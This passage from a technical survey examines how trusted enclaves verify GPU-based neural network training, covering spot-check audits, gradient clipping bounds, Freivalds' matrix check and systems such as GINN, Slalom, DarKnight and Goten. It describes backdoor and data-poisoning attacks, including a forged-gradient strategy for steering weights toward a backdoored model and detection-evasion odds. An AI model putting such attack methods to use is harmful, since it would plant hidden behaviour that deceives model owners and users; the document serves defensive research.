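AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, also checks the work afterwards. It divides training into blocks of layers and steps. The provider stores the data that passes between blocks during training and sends the client hashes of it. The client does not reveal which blocks it will check until the audit. A TEE then confirms that the stored data matches the hashes, recomputes the chosen blocks and compares the results. The data leaving one block must also match the data entering the next, so the provider cannot change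 the model between blocks. If the client is still suspicious, it can audit more blocks later.

Block size affects the client's chance of detecting tampering. Suppose a provider tampers with eight consecutive steps in the same block. If the client checks a random 10% of the blocks, it has a 10% chance of finding the problem. If it could instead check each step independently with 10% probability, it would have a 57% chance. Smaller blocks narrow this gap but require the provider to hash and store more data.

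An auditor may also be able to improve on random checks. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies audits that use sealed training records to rank parts of a run by loss and the size of the weight updates. The ranking could help an auditor find crude tampering with fewer checks. However, an attacker who knows the ranking rule could try to make tampered steps look ordinary, so the auditor would still need to check some low-ranked steps at random.

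## Limiting the damage of steps that go unchecked

Random checks will probably miss a single tampered step, and without a limit on the gradient, one step can replace the whole model. GINN therefore clips every gradient that the GPU reports, including those from unchecked steps. Clipping adds little computation, about one comparison per weight, and was already a common way to stop an occasional huge gradient from ruining a training run.

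### How far a tampered step can move a weight

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues describe clipping as forcing the gradients into a narrow interval. With a limit c on each entry of the gradient, the enclave replaces the entry g by

clip(g) = sign(g) × min(|g|, c)

Clipping leaves entries between −c and c unchanged. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), which uses the same definition, calls clipping inactive in a run where no entry exceeds the limit.

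Plain gradient descent changes each weight by α times its clipped entry, so one step moves a weight by at most αc. For M tampered steps,

total push on one weight ≤ Mαc

If the learning rate changes during training, Mα becomes the sum of the learning rates at the tampered steps.

GINN's CIFAR-10 experiments used c = 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. At those settings, one tampered step could change a weight by at most 0.00005, and 70 steps by at most 0.0035. The one-step takeover would work only if every weight in the attacker's model were already within 0.00005 of the corresponding weight in the official model.

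The bound applies only to how far the false gradients can move the weights. The weights can end up twice that far from where an honest step would have left them, because the correct gradient might have moved them in the opposite direction. Later honest steps start from the altered weights and may narrow or widen the gap.

Ge and colleagues instead limit the length of the whole gradient vector. At every step, their TEE rejects any gradient longer than C, with a tiny allowance for rounding. An attacker can concentrate that length in a few weights or spread it over all of them. A limit on each entry allows a longer vector overall. With 10 million weights and c = 0.0005, the vector's length can reach about 1.6.

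Momentum weakens the bound. Its sum of past gradients shrinks by a factor μ at every step, so a false gradient goes on pushing after the step in which it arrived:

αc × (1 + μ + μ² + …) = αc / (1 − μ)

With momentum μ, the bound for M tampered steps becomes Mαc / (1 − μ). At the common choice μ = 0.9, this is ten times the bound for plain gradient descent. About two thirds of a tampered step's effect occurs within ten steps, so momentum helps an attacker much more in the middle of a run than at the very end.

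Whether a given bound is tight enough depends on the distance to the nearest backdoored model, which can be very small. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg, Goel, Kumar and colleagues searched for backdoored versions of trained text classifiers in which no weight had moved by more than a fixed amount. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence. When weights could move by 0.001, the backdoor worked 52 to 59% of the time, which is close to chance with two labels. At 0.01 it worked 92 to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by about four points in the worst case and rose slightly in two others.

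Under GINN's initial CIFAR-10 settings, an attacker needs 200 tampered steps to move a weight by 0.01 with plain gradient descent, but only 20 with a momentum of 0.9. At a verification rate of 0.1, the attacker has practically no chance of getting 200 steps past the enclave and a 12% chance of getting 20 past it. Small text classifiers may be a poor guide to image networks, but *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) gives a reason to expect that small weight changes can create backdoors in image networks too. It analyzes a simple two-class model and finds that a small change is enough if the trigger is strong and sits where the data hardly vary, such as a blank corner of a picture.

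The learning rate schedule also provides some protection. In GINN's CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate fell tenfold three times, from 0.1 to 0.0001. By the end, a single false gradient could change a weight by at most 0.00000005, so an attacker could not plant a backdoor in the last step. The attacker would have to act earlier, and the backdoor would have to survive the honest training that follows.

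### Why the argument changes under Adam

GINN used Adam for two of its three small datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the traffic signs of GTSRB. If m is Adam's running average of a weight's gradients and v is that of their squares, then, leaving out some details, Adam moves the weight by

α × m / √v

If every gradient becomes k times larger, m and √v do too, so their ratio and the step stay the same. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the method in *Adam* (2014), present this as an advantage because the user can set the step size through α without knowing the scale of the gradients. It also means the clipping limit c no longer sets the step size. If c is so low that nearly every entry is clipped to +c or −c, halving c barely changes the step.

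*Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) derives the same cancellation for a limit on the gradient's length. *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022) reports a test with a 16-layer GPT-2 language model. The limit was low enough to clip the gradient of every batch, yet the final training loss was 2.79 with clipping and 2.76 without.

Under Adam, how far an attacker can move a weight in one step depends on the learning rate α. Kingma and Ba put the usual step at no more than about α. With the standard decay factors of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, their bound for a single gradient after a long series of zeros is about 3.2α. Tampering with several steps in a row can exceed this. If the correct gradients for a weight have long been close to zero and the GPU then reports the limit c ten times running, m rises to 0.65c but √v reaches only 0.10c, so the weight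 moves by 6.5α on the tenth step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a ceiling of about 7.3α per step late in training, regardless of c.

In the GTSRB experiments, the clipping limit and the learning rate were both 0.0001. With plain gradient descent, these values would limit each weight change to 0.00000001 per step, so an attacker would need a million steps to move a weight by 0.01. With Adam's ordinary step of about 0.0001, the same change takes around 100 steps. The low learning rate therefore provided most of the traffic-sign models' protection. Clipping could still prevent a false gradient from being far larger than the correct ones in Adam's averages, but it did not impose the bound Mαc.

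An enclave could limit the update itself, since it performs every update anyway. *Adafactor* (2018), which introduces another optimizer, notes that an adaptive method's update can exceed a limit placed on the gradient, and scales down the final update instead. It limits the average size of the update across a whole weight matrix, so a few weights could still move a long way. To guarantee a limit for every weight, the enclave would have to cap each weight's update separately. A cap well below α would slow honest training too.

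### The backdoor experiments on small images

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested how many steps an attacker needs to tamper with. At each tampered step, their simulated attacker fills part of the batch with triggered images from every class, all labelled as the attacker's target class. The attack stops once the model assigns that label to enough triggered images, and resumes if the success rate falls below a second threshold.

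The table breaks down the 267 successful models, out of more than 600, by dataset. The last column gives the approximate highest verification rate plotted, with each rate calculated for a 99.9% chance of detection. The shortest attacks require the highest rates.

| Dataset | Optimizer | Clipping limit | Initial learning rate | Accuracy required on clean / triggered images | Successful models | Highest verification rate |
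|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 95% / 85% | 49 | about 4% |
| GTSRB | Adam | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 95% / 85% | 124 | about 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 90% / 85% | 94 | about 20% |

By the detection formula, these rates correspond to roughly 170 tampered steps for MNIST, 115 for GTSRB and 35 for CIFAR-10. An enclave that checks a tenth of the steps has a 2.5% chance of missing a 35-step attack. Only the CIFAR-10 training used momentum, and it had by far the highest learning rate. This may explain why attacks on it could be so short, although the networks and images also differed.

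The trigger made a large difference. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried six:

- a large patch in several colours
- small marks with little colour variation in two corners
- conversion to greyscale
- the Instagram filter Kelvin
- a rotation of the colours
- a colour rotation combined with the Instagram filter Nashville

The large patch worked best on all three datasets. The researchers think the model remembers it longer than the small marks because it covers more pixels. The last four triggers alter the whole picture, and the network needs many steps to learn them. A clean image and its filtered copy share most of their shapes but have different labels, so training on both pushes many of the same weights in opposite directions.

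The attacks began 20%, 50% or 90% of the way through training. An early attacker benefits from the high learning rate, but the network is still changing quickly and soon loses the backdoor. Later, the network is more stable, but the learning rate is so low that the attacker can barely change it. Attacks work best when the loss on clean images is already low and the learning rate is still high enough to implant the backdoor. On MNIST, an easy task that the network learns within a few epochs (passes through the data), early attacks worked best and the backdoor usually lasted.

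The attacks put the trigger in 10%, 50% or 90% of the images in a batch. They were generally effective when at least half the images had the trigger, but very high shares could spoil the model's accuracy on clean images. On GTSRB, no attack at the high end produced a model that came close to the clean accuracy of an honestly trained one.

A real attacker would use the best combination of these choices, so the shortest successful attacks matter more than the typical ones. The experiments also provide little evidence of how much of the attackers' effort was due to clipping, because the published results for the successful models cover only one clipping limit per dataset and include no matching attacks on unclipped training.

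### The ImageNet results

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues did vary the limit in their ImageNet experiments. They reset the last five layers of a ResNet34, which hold about half of its weights, and retrained only those layers for 30 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell tenfold at epochs 4, 7 and 13. From the third epoch, the attacker filled half of each batch with triggered images, using the large coloured patch as the trigger. The attacker aimed to make the model give one target label to triggered images from either 10 or 50 of the 1,000 classes.

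| Classes attacked | Clipping limit | Clean accuracy | Success on triggered images | Tampered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 280 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 280 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 2,540 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 181 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 181 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1,380 |

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues conclude that the limits of 5 and 2 force the attacker to continue for longer. The table doesn't support this, because the two limits give identical results. The simplest explanation is that no entry of the gradient exceeded 2 during the attack, so neither limit affected it. Clipping must have had some effect, since training with no limit was unstable and reached only about 1% accuracy. The huge gradients may have come from the newly reset layers at the start, before the attack began. But different clipping at the start should have led to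 slightly different models, which makes two exact matches surprising. A mix-up is also possible, because the paper's text gives both the "mild" and the "low" limit as 5.0.

Limits this high would not stop a forged gradient either. At a learning rate of 0.05 and a limit of 2, one step can change every retrained weight by 0.1. A common way of initialising ResNets gives the weights in these convolutional layers a typical size of about 0.02. An attacker in the first few epochs could therefore overwrite most of the retrained part in one step. After epoch 13 the learning rate is 0.00005, so one step can change a weight by only 0.0001.

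The limit of 0.0005 lengthened the attacks by a factor of nine for 10 classes and nearly eight for 50. It is 4,000 times lower than the limit of 2, so most of that reduction had no effect on these attackers, whose gradients were probably already far below 2. It also cut clean accuracy from 0.71 to 0.57, a loss few clients would accept in exchange for a stronger certificate. In the same setting without an attack, accuracy was about 0.72 with the looser limits and 0.61 with the tight one, so clipping alone lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and the attack seems to have lowered it by a further four.

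### What clipping costs an honest client

The tight limit did much less harm on CIFAR-10. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained ResNet56 without any attack, using initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, each with no clipping, a limit of 0.001 and a limit of 0.0005. They ran every combination five times, for 200 epochs per run. At the learning rate of 0.1, both clipped versions ended close to the unclipped one in accuracy, though GOAT reports that they were slightly less accurate at most points in training. The gaps were larger at 0.01. The researchers conclude that the learning rate matters much more than the limit, but their two limits differ only by a factor of two.

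Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 restores the honest model's accuracy, but it also lets each false gradient change the weights ten times as much. The enclave has to apply the same limit to honest and false gradients because it can't distinguish them at an unchecked step. The number of honest steps protects the client, since the model can learn through many small updates over a long run, while the attacker can risk only a few dozen false ones.

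Asvadishirehjini and colleagues suggest that, for large datasets, clipping will do little harm if the limit is not much smaller than a suitable learning rate, but their own results fit this rule poorly. Training went well on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.0005, which was 200 times smaller than the learning rate, but accuracy fell by 11 points on ImageNet, where the limit was only 100 times smaller. A client would have to test candidate limits on its own network, and each test could be expensive for the largest models.

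### When the attacker forges the gradient directly

All of GINN's simulated attackers submit the gradient of a batch that contains triggered images. That is how someone would plant a backdoor by poisoning data, but an attacker who controls the GPU doesn't need to compute the gradient of any images, because at an unchecked step the enclave accepts whatever vector it receives and clips it.

The attacker can first prepare a backdoored model and then steer the official weights towards it. For each weight, the GPU reports a gradient of +c if the official value is too high and −c if it is too low, so every weight moves as fast as the limit allows. If the furthest weight is a distance D from its target, plain gradient descent gets there in about D/(αc) steps, ignoring any honest steps in between. Using the gradient of a poisoned batch is slower, because many of its entries are well below the limit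 and vary from batch to batch.

With the tight ImageNet limit of 0.0005 and the initial learning rate, an attacker would need 400 steps to cover a distance of 0.01. GINN's attackers needed 2,540 and 1,380. The figure of 400 is only an illustration, because the distance comes from the text classifiers of Garg and colleagues. But it suggests that attacks with poisoned images might take far more steps than the best available attack, in which case GINN's verification rates would be too low.

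Ge and colleagues tested forged gradients in 2026, though their attacker is the company training the model, which wants more accuracy than its promised privacy noise allows. The company trains a second model without the noise and saves checkpoints along the way. At each tampered step, it steers the official model towards one of these checkpoints. It can choose the one from about the same point in training, the one nearest to the official model or the final one.

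For the language models, the attacker looks for the gradient vector of length at most C that will bring the model closest to the target after a full update by AdamW, a variant of Adam. It starts with a vector of length C in the direction that, to a first approximation, reduces the distance fastest. It then refines the vector up to 100 times, shrinking it whenever it exceeds the limit. The attacker knows the optimizer's running averages but not the noise that the TEE is about to add. Ge and colleagues also placed the tampered steps near the point in training where they would most affect the final model.

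These attacks achieved little in 40 to 60 steps under strong privacy noise. Fifty tampered steps gained more than a point only on Purchase, a classification task based on shopping records. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by +0.20, −0.24 and −0.21 points for 40, 50 and 60 steps, which looks like chance variation. For GPT-2 medium on WebNLG, a task that turns structured facts into text, the best attack added 0.98 points to the BLEU score, a measure of text quality, while training without noise would have added almost 11.

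In a longer attack on CIFAR-10, the damage depended strongly on the amount of noise. Ge and colleagues tampered with 120 of 5,000 steps at three privacy levels. In the table, ε is the privacy parameter, and a higher value means less noise and weaker privacy protection.

| ε | Honest private training | Target at the same point | Nearest target | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.48% | 54.20% | 52.81% | 53.83% |
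| 4 | 65.80% | 65.09% | 64.83% | 65.81% |
| 8 | 72.23% | 83.21% | 72.99% | 85.38% |

The model trained with no privacy noise reached 92.38% accuracy. At ε = 8, the best attack therefore recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the noise by tampering with 2.4% of the steps. The choice of target alone changed the result by more than 12 points, so an attack may fail more because of the attacker's method than because of the defence.

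An enclave that checked 10% of the steps would almost certainly catch a 120-step attack. If it checked only 2% of them, as Ge and colleagues did in one of their CIFAR-10 speed tests, the company would have a 9% chance of escaping detection. The researchers chose their threshold of 50 tampered steps from experiments at ε = 2. At ε = 8, they report the effect on accuracy only for 120 steps, so a considerably shorter attack might be worthwhile.

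### Why a backdoor may need fewer steps

The reassuring results at ε = 2 and ε = 4 don't apply to the traffic-sign company. GINN adds no privacy noise, so its attacker can steer training more precisely than any attacker Ge and colleagues tested. Planting a backdoor is also a narrower goal than raising CIFAR-10 accuracy by several points, which requires better answers on a wide variety of images. A backdoor adds one association between a patch and a label, and the model can keep its existing answers on everything else.

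Ge and colleagues also draw an analogy with a theoretical result on distributed learning. If the loss function is smooth and convex (it has a single valley), false gradients within a fixed distance of the correct ones can raise the final loss only by a limited amount. They make clear that this proves nothing about neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex. Even if the result did apply, it would help little against backdoors, because a backdoored model can have a very low loss on clean data.

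Recent work on poisoned data gives more reason for caution. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies how strong a trigger must be when only a small fraction of the training examples contain it. Cutting the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong in a model whose internal features stay fixed, but only about three times as strong in a simple model that learns its features, as modern networks do. Poisoning a small fraction of the examples has a negligible effect on clean accuracy. The paper proves these results for a single artificial neuron, and its experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are consistent with them.

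Seddik and Seddik also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that poisoning a language model takes about the same number of malicious documents even when models differ greatly in size. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues had expected that attacks on models trained on very large datasets would need many more tampered steps. If the number of tampered steps an attack needs also stays constant, the enclave must still check as large a share of the steps in a longer run.

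The number of poisoned examples doesn't determine the number of tampered steps, because an attacker can put many malicious documents into one batch, although clipping then limits their combined effect. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model. The example has to be extremely large, and the required size grows with the number of clean examples, so clipping should reduce its effect. A run of 200 epochs would also use the example 200 times, giving the enclave 200 chances to find it.

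These results don't show the smallest number of forged gradients that can plant a lasting backdoor under GINN's limits. An experiment could measure it by running the optimized attack of Ge and colleagues without privacy noise and with a backdoored model as its target. If the number for CIFAR-10 were ten steps instead of 35, an enclave would have to check about half of the run to keep its 99.9% chance of detection.

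## Checking matrix products without recomputing them

Most of the computation in a spot check is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' check lets the enclave test the GPU's matrix products with far less arithmetic than computing them would take, so the enclave needs to compute only the rest of the step itself.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. Suppose the GPU multiplies a matrix A by a matrix B and returns C. The enclave draws a random vector r, a single column of numbers, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Computing both sides requires only matrix-vector products.

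Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a pair of matrices small enough to check by hand. With a semicolon between rows, they are

A = [2, 3; 3, 4]  B = [1, −6; 1, 6]  AB = [5, 6; 7, 6]

Suppose the GPU swaps the two columns of the answer and reports C = [6, 5; 6, 7]. A test that compares only row and column sums misses this, because the swap leaves every sum unchanged. Freivalds' check with r = (1, 2) gives

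Br = (−11, 13)
A(Br) = (17, 19)
Cr = (16, 20)

The last two lines differ, so the enclave rejects C. The correct product would have given (17, 19).

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r for every r. An incorrect one passes only if its errors cancel when it is multiplied by r. In the example, this happens when the two entries of r are equal, as in (1, 1). If the enclave draws each entry at random from a set S of |S| numbers, the two are equal with probability 1/|S|.

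Suppose C has a wrong entry, and the enclave has drawn every entry of r except the one that multiplies it. At most one of the |S| possible values for the remaining entry can make the errors in that row cancel out, so the check misses any error with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the check k times with fresh vectors reduces this probability to at most 1/|S|^k. Freivalds used vectors of zeros and ones, which miss an error at most half the time, so 20 repetitions bring the probability below one in a million.

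This argument requires a field, meaning a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. Whole numbers that wrap around at a prime form a field, but ordinary 32-bit integers, which wrap around at 2³², do not. With these integers, an error of 2³¹ wraps around to zero whenever r multiplies it by an even number.

For N × N matrices, computing the product the usual way takes N³ multiplications and the check takes 3N². At N = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications versus three million. But the check saves nothing when B is a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out, because computing the product is then no more work than checking it. Repeated checks can also be slower than the multiplication when the matrices are small. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports timings on three kinds of chip for ten repetitions of the check, run one vector at a time. These took 2 to 29 times as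 long as the multiplication for small matrices, and 3 to 12% as long for matrices of 16,384 rows or more.

The enclave must have the final version of C before it draws r. An attacker who knew that r would be (1, 2) could report [7, 5; 7, 6], a wrong product that also gives (17, 19) when multiplied by r. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore requires the verifier to freeze the claimed product first and keep the vector secret.

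### The three products in a training step

A fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, needs three matrix products per training step. Let X be the layer's inputs, with one row per example in the batch, and W its weights, with one row per output. The backward pass supplies G, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A superscript T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

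| What the GPU computes | Product | What the enclave compares |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Y = XWᵀ | X(Wᵀr) with Yr |
| Weight gradient | ∇W = GᵀX | Gᵀ(Xr) with (∇W)r |
| Input gradient, for the layer below | ∇X = GW | G(Wr) with (∇X)r |

With a batch of b examples, i inputs and o outputs, each product takes b × i × o multiplications and each check takes i × o + b(i + o). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a batch of 64, the product takes 1.07 billion multiplications and the check takes 17 million, which is 62 times fewer. With a batch of one, checking does not reduce the number of multiplications. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, need the same three products after the program copies the patches of the image into a matrix.

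A passed check shows only that C is the product of the A and B that the enclave used, so the enclave must also make sure that A and B are the right matrices. It starts from the batch and the saved weights, checks the first layer's outputs, applies the layer's nonlinear function itself, and uses the result as the input to the next layer. It then works backward through the layers to check the gradients in the same way. Finally, it compares the weight gradients it has verified with the ones the GPU reported during training.

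### How Slalom uses the check for inference

Slalom, the 2018 system for running trained models, computes linear layers in a finite field so that the check is exact. Tramèr and Boneh multiply every weight and input by 256 and round to a whole number, so 0.73 becomes 187. The GPU and the enclave work with these integers modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which is large enough that no value in the networks they tested wraps around. After each layer, the enclave divides the result by 256 and rounds again. Rounding lowered accuracy on ImageNet by at most half a percentage point, with VGG16, for example, falling from 71.0% to 70.6%.

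The enclave checks each layer twice using random numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so a false layer output has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of accepting any wrong result below one in 22 billion.

Slalom's largest savings come from having the enclave multiply each layer's weights by a secret random vector once, in advance, and store the result. This is possible because a trained model's weights don't change. Checking a layer then takes one multiplication for each input value and one for each output value, even for a single image. The enclave also no longer needs the weights, which for VGG16 cuts the data it has to hold from 550 MB to 36 MB. It can use the same vector for many images as long as the vector stays hidden from the GPU.

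With this preparation, VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave. MobileNet, a network designed to do little arithmetic per layer, ran 3.6 times as fast, or 6.4 times in a version without some of the nonlinear steps. Without preparation, verifying a product of square matrices of up to 2,048 rows inside SGX was only 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it, although the number of multiplications would suggest a factor in the hundreds. On the same CPU outside the enclave, the speedup reached one to two orders of magnitude as the matrices grew, so SGX's handling of memory probably explains much of the difference.

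Each weight update during training makes the stored products out of date, so the enclave has to read all the weights again and multiply them by the random vector. For a fully connected layer, this takes as much arithmetic as running one example through the layer. One such multiplication still serves all the examples in a batch, as in the table above, so Tramèr and Boneh expected very large batches to be most efficient for training. However, large batches are awkward in an enclave with 128 MB of protected memory. Nothing can be computed in advance for the weight gradient, because both matrices in its product change with every batch.

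This division of labour causes a different problem for language models, whose attention layers compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones. The resulting table grows with the square of the text's length, and for 6,000 tokens it has 36 million entries per attention head. Under Slalom's scheme, the enclave would have to receive these tables from the GPU and apply an exponential function to every entry. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) moves the exponentials to the GPU as well and verifies them in the TEE, an Intel TDX virtual machine. The system processed 6,000-token prompts 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a direct adaptation of Slalom's approach, but it covers only inference.

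### GINN's error bound

Freivalds' check gives GINN a second way to miss tampering, since the enclave may select a tampered step and still accept a false product. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues account for it in their Theorem 2. If δ is the probability that the matrix checks accept a tampered step and c is again the share of tampered steps, each verification finds tampering with probability (1 − δ)c instead of c. The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 1, and the required verification rate becomes

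p > (1/T) × [ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − (1 − δ)c) − 1]

The formula is right apart from the rounding term discussed earlier, but the value they use for δ is wrong in general. For a step with m matrix products and k repetitions of each check, they take

δ = 1/|S|^(mk)

This is the chance that m false products all pass, but an attacker has no reason to falsify all of them. Correct products always pass, so an attacker who falsifies one product has to get past only that product's k repetitions, and succeeds with probability at most 1/|S|^k.

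One false product is also enough to do damage. The attacker can falsify a single layer's weight gradient, or falsify the last layer's outputs and compute everything after that honestly. In the second case, every later product is correct for the inputs the enclave has accepted, but the gradient is wrong throughout the network.

The effect of the mistake depends on S, and the paper gives no value for |S| or k. With one repetition and vectors of zeros and ones, VGG16's 48 or so products would make GINN's δ about 4 in a quadrillion, but the true value is one half. At a verification rate of 0.1, a run with 70 tampered steps would then escape detection 2.8% of the time instead of 0.06%, and the enclave would have to verify about twice as many steps to compensate. With a million possible values for each entry of r, the true δ is at most one in a million and the effect on the verification rate is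 negligible, so the error is easy to repair. Slalom's bound for a network of n layers, n/|S|^k, is conservative because it grows with the number of layers, whereas GINN's shrinks.

The handling of number formats is a more serious gap. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues note that the check applies when the matrix entries belong to a field, but they don't describe a conversion to field elements like Slalom's. Neural networks normally train in floating point, which rounds after every operation, so A(Br) and Cr will usually differ slightly even when C is correct. An enclave that required exact equality would therefore reject correct results, and their paper gives no tolerance for the comparison.

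A tolerance also changes the probability of a miss. Ji and colleagues replace the entries of r with random numbers from a normal distribution. In exact arithmetic such a vector misses an error with probability zero. If the enclave accepts differences of up to τ, and σ is the length of a row of errors in C, then that row escapes with probability

2Φ(τ/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ is 100 times the tolerance, the chance is 0.8%, and repetitions soon make it tiny. When σ equals the tolerance, it is 68%. Ji and colleagues were concerned with hardware faults, whose size nobody chooses, whereas an attacker can deliberately keep each error small. The 1/|S| guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a GINN that trains in floating point.

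### What the check gained inside the enclave

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured how many ImageNet images per second their SGX enclave could process in a training step, first when it computed every matrix product itself and then when it used Freivalds' check.

| Network | Forward pass | Backward pass | Whole step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.93 → 1.60 | 0.42 → 1.04 | 0.29 → 0.63 | 2.2× |
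| VGG16 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 0.47 → 1.05 | 0.33 → 0.70 | 2.1× |
| ResNet152 | 1.05 → 1.15 | 0.73 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 1.2× |
| ResNet34 | 3.93 → 4.41 | 2.24 → 3.01 | 1.43 → 1.79 | 1.3× |

The backward pass gained more in every network, as one would expect, because it contains two of the three products in each layer.

The VGG networks gained more than the ResNets because they do their arithmetic in fewer, larger matrix products. VGG19 needs roughly a billion multiplications per layer for each image, while ResNet152 has many small layers and needs less than a tenth as many per layer. Most of ResNet152's convolutions also use 1 × 1 filters, and Tramèr and Boneh found that such layers save less than those with 3 × 3 filters. This may be why ResNet34, which uses mainly 3 × 3 filters, did slightly better than ResNet152.

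ResNets also require more enclave work that the check cannot shorten, such as batch normalization. In *DarKnight*, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021) timed training inside SGX with different software and found that linear operations took 84% of the time for VGG16 but only 61% for ResNet50. Even if checking took no time, those shares would limit the speedup to about 6-fold for VGG16 and 2.6-fold for ResNet50. GINN's speedups are well below both limits, so the checks, or the memory traffic they cause, must still take considerable time.

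Asvadishirehjini and colleagues conclude that the check generally brings no benefit on the small images of CIFAR-10, because the layers fit in protected memory and the matrices are small. In their measurements of nine VGG variants, however, the check made the whole step 3 to 41% faster. It made the forward pass 7 to 24% slower, but the backward pass ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast. These figures look noisy, since two versions of VGG13 that differ only in their small final layers gained 3% and 39%. The median, a modest gain of around 20%, is a fair summary.

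Even with the check, an enclave is far too slow to verify every step at the GPU's pace. The unprotected GPU trained ResNet34 on about 60 images per second, more than 30 times the enclave's rate with the check. GINN therefore also needs to sample steps at random, and a faster check lets the same enclave verify a larger share of them.

### Comparing the answers of several GPUs

DarKnight (2021) checks linear operations by giving several GPUs overlapping work, though Hashemi and colleagues designed it mainly to keep training data private. The enclave mixes a few inputs with random noise and sends each GPU one of the mixtures. Because the GPUs perform only linear operations on the mixtures, the enclave can separate the results afterwards.

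In a simplified example, the enclave hides an image x with a noise vector n, sending x + n to one GPU and x + 2n to a second. The GPUs multiply these by the weights W and return y₁ and y₂, and the enclave recovers Wx as 2y₁ − y₂. If a third GPU receives x + 3n and returns y₃, the enclave can also check whether y₁ + y₃ = 2y₂. A false result from one GPU breaks this equation. The real system uses secret random coefficients, combines several images at once, and works in a finite field, where uniformly random noise prevents any single mixture from revealing anything about the images.

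To process K inputs together and tolerate M colluding GPUs, DarKnight needs at least K + M + 1 GPUs. Hashemi and colleagues state that it can detect tampering as long as one GPU remains honest, and suggest that clients rent GPUs in different regions or from different providers. This threat model excludes GINN's attacker, who controls the whole machine. If all the GPUs replaced W with the same false weights V, their answers would agree and the enclave would decode Vx. Freivalds' check would catch this because the enclave computes its side of the comparison from its own copy of the weights.

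Hashemi and colleagues describe the redundant check only for layer outputs. The GPUs compute the input gradients from unmixed data, and the paper does not explain how the enclave would verify these gradients.

On ImageNet, DarKnight trained an average of 6.5 times as fast as SGX alone. Its published ratios work out to speedups of about 11 times for VGG16, 5 times for ResNet50 and 3 times for MobileNetV2 when communication overlapped with computation. Three unprotected GPUs were 24 to 41 times as fast as DarKnight. The training measurements used two inputs and three GPUs, one fewer GPU than the integrity check requires, so they appear to show the speed of private training without verification. For inference, Hashemi and colleagues timed a version with the check, which ran VGG16 about 13 times as fast as SGX alone and 1.45 times as fast as Slalom.

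### Hiding the work without checking it

*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) hides the weights as well as the data from the GPUs. It uses three servers that must not collude, such as servers at competing cloud companies. Two have SGX enclaves, each holding the full data and model. To multiply two matrices, the enclaves split each matrix into random-looking shares that add up to the original, and each enclave gives one share of each matrix to the GPU on its own server. The third server's GPU multiplies the two random matrices that the enclaves use to mask their inputs. Adding the three GPUs' results cancels the masks and leaves the product of the original matrices.

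No step in this protocol checks what the GPUs return. If one GPU adds 1 to an entry of its result, the same error appears in the final product and the enclaves continue training with it. Ng and colleagues assume that the servers follow the protocol and rely on the TEE for the integrity of the code, but the GPUs lie outside the TEE. Goten therefore offers privacy but does not protect the integrity of training against a malicious GPU. The enclaves could easily apply Freivalds' check to the product, since they know both original matrices.

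Goten solves the problem of training in a finite field, which GINN leaves open. At every iteration, it finds the largest value in each layer's weights and inputs, scales the numbers to fit into 8 bits, and converts the results back to floating point for the other operations. This lets the scale change with the weights, whereas Slalom's scale is fixed. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 trained this way reached 89% accuracy within 40 hours. The unquantized network reached 90% within 200 epochs, but the quantized one did not.

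Ng and colleagues report 196,733 training images per hour, 6.84 times the rate of a system that ran everything in an enclave. They calculated this figure from timings on two sets of machines, because their cloud servers had GPUs but no working SGX. They timed communication and GPU work on the cloud servers, with SGX simulated, and the rest on a desktop computer with real SGX. Better memory handling also contributed to the speedup, since the nonlinear layers became eight times as fast even though they never leave the enclave.

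### Offloading the audit in federated learning

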